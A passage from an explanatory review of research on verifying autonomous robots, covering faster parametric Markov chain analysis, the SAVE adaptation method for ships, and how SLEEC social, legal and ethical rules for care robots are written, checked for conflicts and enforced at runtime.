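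If the fragments are too small, the remaining model is still hard to analyse, and if they are too large, the fragments themselves are hard to analyse. Fang and colleagues suggest starting with a limit of 10 to 30 states per fragment, which the software may exceed when it cannot find a valid place to cut.

The researchers tested the method on 62 models of a currency trading system, a vending machine and a communication process, allowing an hour for each analysis. It completed all 186 analyses, while the standard tools Storm and PRISM completed 92 and 55. For one version of the trading system, Storm's formula had 593,426 arithmetic operations and took 71 minutes to evaluate. The new method's formulas had 2,629 operations and took 13 milliseconds, which is fast enough to use during a mission.

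The new method speeds up the analysis of simple models less, and it slows some down. Storm was faster for most models with up to 20 variables. For one vending machine model with few variables, Storm's formula took a millisecond to evaluate, while the fragmented version took almost two minutes because the new method had treated many constant exit probabilities as variables. Inserting the constants made the formulas about as small as Storm's, and the team planned to add this step to the tool. In the meantime, the tool passes models with few variables straight to Storm.

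The six-chain mission has only eight unknown rates: one for success at each chain, one for damage and one for harmless failure. Fragments help least with models that have so few. Fang and colleagues did not test their method on this mission, and their software handles only discrete-time Markov chains. Fragments would also reduce only the computation for each check, and the number of plans would still grow exponentially.

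### Conditions outside the design

New measurements can correct the probabilities in a model, but the system may also meet conditions outside its operational design domain. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method for handling such conditions. All but one of the team work at York. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy supported the research, and the paper does not credit the node.

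SAVE divides the design domain into situations. For an autonomous ship, each situation combines the density of two types of vessel nearby (none, low or high for each) with the time to the nearest possible collision (short or long), giving 18 situations. Tests before deployment give the probabilities of moving from one situation to another or into a failure. At sea, the ship updates these probabilities and checks again whether it would meet its requirements. If it would break one, the software finds the situation from which the ship would fall furthest short of its requirements, and changes the model so that the ship stops there. It then repeats the check and does the same for other situations if necessary.

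The team tested this in a simplified simulation, randomly changing the probabilities to represent unforeseen conditions. They allowed SAVE to block at most four situations. A fixed controller broke at least one requirement in all 20 cases, while SAVE found a controller that met the requirements in 14.

These results are preliminary, and the requirements were very loose. The probability of a near collision within the next 50 situations only had to stay below 0.95, which permits a risk of about 6 per cent in each situation. The model also assumes that nothing more can go wrong once the ship has stopped, but a real ship that makes an emergency stop in a busy channel may still be hit. The random changes affected only how often known situations followed one another, and the ship's model has no state for a hazard that does not fit any of the listed situations.

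The York group has also applied runtime verification to robots in closer contact with people. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), by Yasmin Rafiq, Gricel Vázquez and colleagues including Calinescu and Sanja Dogramadzi, models the process of dressing a person as a parametric Markov chain. The robot updates the model's probabilities from its sensors and the person's feedback, and uses the model to choose how to respond when a garment snags.

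In *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025), Calinescu, Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues describe ULTIMATE, a framework for systems that are too varied for one Markov model. It connects models of different types, so that a probability calculated from one can become a parameter of another. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, supports ULTIMATE through Safeguarded AI, its programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. Vázquez and colleagues cite this work as a possible way to verify larger systems with SAVE.

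## How can an adapting system be kept within social, legal and ethical rules?

The methods described so far keep a robot within numerical limits on damage, energy and time, but a plan can meet all these limits and still be unacceptable. When a system has more ways to recover, more of them may break the SLEEC rules that the node made part of resilience. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, say that such rules limit an agent's freedom and so place "much needed constraints on resilience mechanisms".

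### From principles to rules

In that paper, eight York researchers draw on moral philosophy and law to show how a principle such as privacy can become a rule that a robot can follow. They start from a list of principles, chiefly the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic duties, which include avoiding harm, acting justly and keeping faith with others. They do not rank the principles, because each one's importance depends on the situation. They then give each principle a proxy, which is something the robot can detect or do. For example, asking for consent can stand in for respect for autonomy.

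Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers next write simple rules and look for cases where following them would be wrong. For example, a robot that helps people dress might have a rule to open the curtains when the user asks. This respects the user's autonomy but threatens their privacy if they are undressed, so the rule needs an exception for that case. The group repeats this until nobody raises a new concern.

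Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues build this method into a five-stage process in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), which acknowledges the node's grant. Their example is ALMI, a prototype home robot with an arm and wheels that supports people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the user cook a simple pasta dish, and calls for help if it finds the user on the floor or there is a fire.

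In stage 1, the team lists what the robot can sense and do. A camera that can spot a fall also raises privacy concerns, and a robot that can tell when someone is unwell needs a way to fetch help. Stage 2 produces the rules, in a formal language that reads almost like English. The first ALMI rule, R1, is:

`when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`

MealTime is the trigger, and InformUser is the response required within ten minutes. The part after "unless" is an exception, or "defeater", with its own response. userOccupied is a "measure", a piece of information the robot can look up whenever it needs to. A rule may have several exceptions, and if more than one applies, the last, outermost one takes priority.

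Two more rules cover emergencies. R2 requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. R3 requires it to call within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but if the person does not assent, it must not call for four minutes.

### Conflicts and redundant rules

Stage 3 checks the rules for faults. R2 and R3 conflict if a user falls and refuses help, and a smoke alarm sounds a minute later. R2 then requires a call by minute three, but R3 forbids one until minute four. (The paper's discussion of this conflict gives the ban as three minutes, but its list of rules gives four.)

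Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This gives the robot time to call if the alarm follows the fall, but a robot that puts off the call can still get stuck. If the alarm sounds first, and the user falls and refuses help 90 seconds later, the ban outlasts the deadline for the call. The shorter ban also makes a refusal count for only one minute, even when there is no fire. An exception to the ban for smoke alarms would avoid both problems.

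A redundant rule adds nothing to the others. The paper gives no ALMI example, but a fourth rule requiring a call within five minutes of a smoke alarm would be redundant, since any robot that obeys R2 also obeys it. Redundant rules do no immediate harm, but they can cause harm later if someone changes one rule and forgets to change the other.

### Two ways to check a rule set

The first method uses process algebra, a mathematical notation for sequences of events that interact. The York toolkit SLEEC-TK translates the rules into tock-CSP, a process algebra in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. A program then explores the sequences of events that a pair of rules allows. If it finds a situation in which the robot cannot obey both rules, they conflict. If obeying one always means obeying the other, one of them is redundant.

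The second method, satisfiability checking, translates the whole rule set into logical formulas. A program called LEGOS then searches for a history of timed events that makes all the formulas true. To test whether a rule is redundant, it searches for a history that breaks that rule but obeys all the others. If none exists, the rule is redundant.

Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give an example from DAISY, the hospital triage system. One rule requires DAISY to examine a patient's state when it meets them. A second requires it to announce that it intends to examine them, and a third requires the examination to follow the announcement. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, but neither does so alone, so a check that only compares rules in pairs would miss the redundancy.

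Satisfiability checking can also test the rules against lists of what must never happen and what must remain possible, provided someone has written them. This reveals a worse fault in R3. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot from calling for help when the person needs it most. The revised rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a way to tell whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising an answer. The check assumes that the robot recognises answers correctly. If its neural network misclassifies a groan as a reply, the robot may follow the revised rule and still delay the call.

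An advantage of process algebra is that engineers can also use it to check the robot's design. In stage 4, they build the rules into the robot through its training data and through "guardrails", software that blocks forbidden actions. Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrails but report no tests of them. As they describe it, after a fall the guardrail blocks the call unless the user assents or a more important rule applies. Taken literally, this brings back the fault with unconscious users that they had just removed from the rule.

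Stage 5 compares a model of the robot's software with the rules. In the ALMI example, engineers have mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The tool produces a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help five minutes later. If the team cannot fix a failure at any stage, even by returning to earlier ones, it should cancel the robot, which the researchers count as a good outcome.

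### Tests of the tools

Both checking methods treat the names in the rules as labels without meaning. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that must both mute its notifications and send the user a warning when its battery is low. Neither method can detect this obvious conflict unless someone specifies that the two actions are incompatible.

In 2024 the team used ChatGPT to suggest such relationships, while people still wrote the rules. It suggested 103 across nine systems. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist reviewed them and accepted 53 by majority vote. The accepted relationships exposed 13 new faults (six conflicts and seven redundant rules), nine of them in DAISY. The suggestions can therefore be useful, but they need human review, since the reviewers rejected almost half. The reviewers co-authored the paper but had not helped develop the method.

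The same paper compared ways of writing rules for a robot that helps people with dementia. A lawyer and a doctor followed the structured process but checked their rules by hand. They wrote 57 rules, in which the software later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundant rules. A philosopher and a psychologist used the full method, with automatic checks, and finished with 26 rules and no remaining faults. Because different people did the two tasks, the difference in the number of rules may have little to do with the software. The automatic checks at least doubled the time needed.

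Finding a fault is only useful if people can understand it. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) asked eight people from fields including law, medicine and engineering to try an early version of their tool. They wrote 233 rules and the tool found 40 faults in them, but its explanations listed the value of every measure at every moment. The team, based at the University of Toronto, then built a version that shows only the relevant values and helps users complete and correct the text of their rules.

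A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor then compared the two versions on rule sets for a forest-protection system, a health monitor, a driver-attention monitor and ALMI. Each person repaired one conflict and one gap in the rules with each version. The new version cut the average time by 43 per cent for conflicts and 52 per cent for gaps, and all four people were faster with it on both tasks. But each person used the two versions on different systems, and with only four people it is hard to separate the effect of the tool from the difficulty of the task. For gaps, the new version also lists existing rules that might be relevant. The list helped when it contained three rules, but was little better than reading the whole set when it contained nine.

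Researchers at York instead used a language model to explain conflicts and suggest repairs. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, tested this with two small groups of experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology. Each group had up to 25 minutes to repair four faults in one rule set with the language model, then four in another without it.

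| Rule set | With the language model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| ALMI | 4 of 4 in 12.5 minutes | 2 of 4 when time ran out |
| Forest-monitoring drone | 4 of 4 in 25 minutes | 2 of 4 when time ran out |

Both groups used the language model first, so practice should have helped them in the second task. This makes the result more impressive, although they may have been tired by then. Participants liked the explanations but had some trouble with incorrect syntax. None of these studies tested whether the repaired rules made a working robot behave better.

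### When consistent rules are still wrong

A rule set can pass every consistency check and still omit an important exception or require something that many people would reject. Townsend and colleagues acknowledged the risk of omissions in 2022, writing that the work of spelling out a principle is "by its very nature, incomplete". A rule that covered every possible circumstance would be too long to use. They instead treat each rule as a default and add exceptions as people discover the need for them. This is a sensible way to maintain rules, but it doesn't help the first user who encounters a missing exception.

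They argue that open consultation makes the resulting rules legitimate even when it does not produce consensus, and accept that some deep moral conflicts may never be resolved.

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) combine this philosophy with the decision ladder, a method from psychology that maps the steps from noticing a situation, through weighing the options, to acting. The robot can notice and act, but people weigh the values in advance. The researchers ask them to imagine that they do not know which position in society they will occupy, a device from the philosopher John Rawls that encourages fair choices. The robot then follows the rules these people have written.

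One example is a care robot whose user refuses medicine. If the medicine is critical, such as insulin for a person with diabetes, preventing harm comes first. The robot administers it and calls for support, immediately or within two hours depending on the urgency. If the medicine is a vitamin tablet, the robot respects the refusal, but calls for support after ten refusals.

The rule for critical medicine is contested. English law generally allows an adult with mental capacity to refuse even life-saving treatment, but the rule does not take into account whether the user has that capacity. The translation into formal language also introduced an error. The English version allows the robot to wait if the urgency is moderate or low, but the formal version allows this only if it is low. A consistency check would not catch the mistake, because each version is consistent on its own. The scenario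 is hypothetical, and Townsend and colleagues left consultation with doctors, carers and patients to future work.

Other researchers doubt that fixed rules can settle such cases. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) argue in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* that an agent must construct, evaluate and justify possible actions itself, using knowledge of the situation that its training may not have supplied. Assadi and Inverardi's *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) keeps SLEEC rules but expresses them in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to help resolve ethical dilemmas. Calinescu and colleagues still list two open problems: value conflicts and how to decide when a rule set is sufficient.

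### Applying the rules while the robot works

Software can already apply SLEEC rules while a system is running. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) translated the rules into classical logic in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, so that standard programs available on robots could reason with them. They warned that the whole system still needs an ethical review. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built on this in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* with a MAPE-K loop that monitors the situation, works out what the rules require and directs the robot to do it. None of these authors is from the node's universities.

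The team wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet. In 750 tests with randomly generated conditions, the software always chose the response that the rules required, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. These tests show that the software follows its rules correctly and quickly, but they cannot show that the rules are good. The team also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, but left out the rule's time limits.

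That rule shows how much depends on the exact meaning of "unless". If a patient stops exercising, the robot normally shows the next exercise after a minute. The exceptions are, in order:

1. if the patient has done too few repetitions, encourage them;
2. if the robot has already encouraged them, ask what they want to do;
3. if the exercise has caused a physical problem, stop the session and alert a nurse.

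In this software, an exception takes effect only if all the earlier ones also apply, so the robot first encourages a patient who is in pain and has done too few repetitions. The team intended this order and left severe problems to the robot's other software. In the York language, the outermost exception that applies takes priority, so with the same list the robot would call the nurse at once.

De Sanctis and colleagues explicitly leave fault recovery and mission replanning to the rest of the robot, so their tests do not cover the choice of a new configuration. When a rule requires an action, the robot drops its planned tasks. If the planner chose those tasks because they kept the risk of failure below 5 per cent, that calculation may no longer hold. The planner could avoid this only by taking the rules into account when it compares plans, as the node originally intended.

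None of the tests described here involved a system that did this. Calinescu and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Partis and colleagues, *Norm-aware workflow adaptation for autonomous agents*, as work on agents that change their behaviour in response to norms they encounter in use. But Calinescu and colleagues say that making such changes during operation without losing the guarantees established beforehand is still an open challenge.
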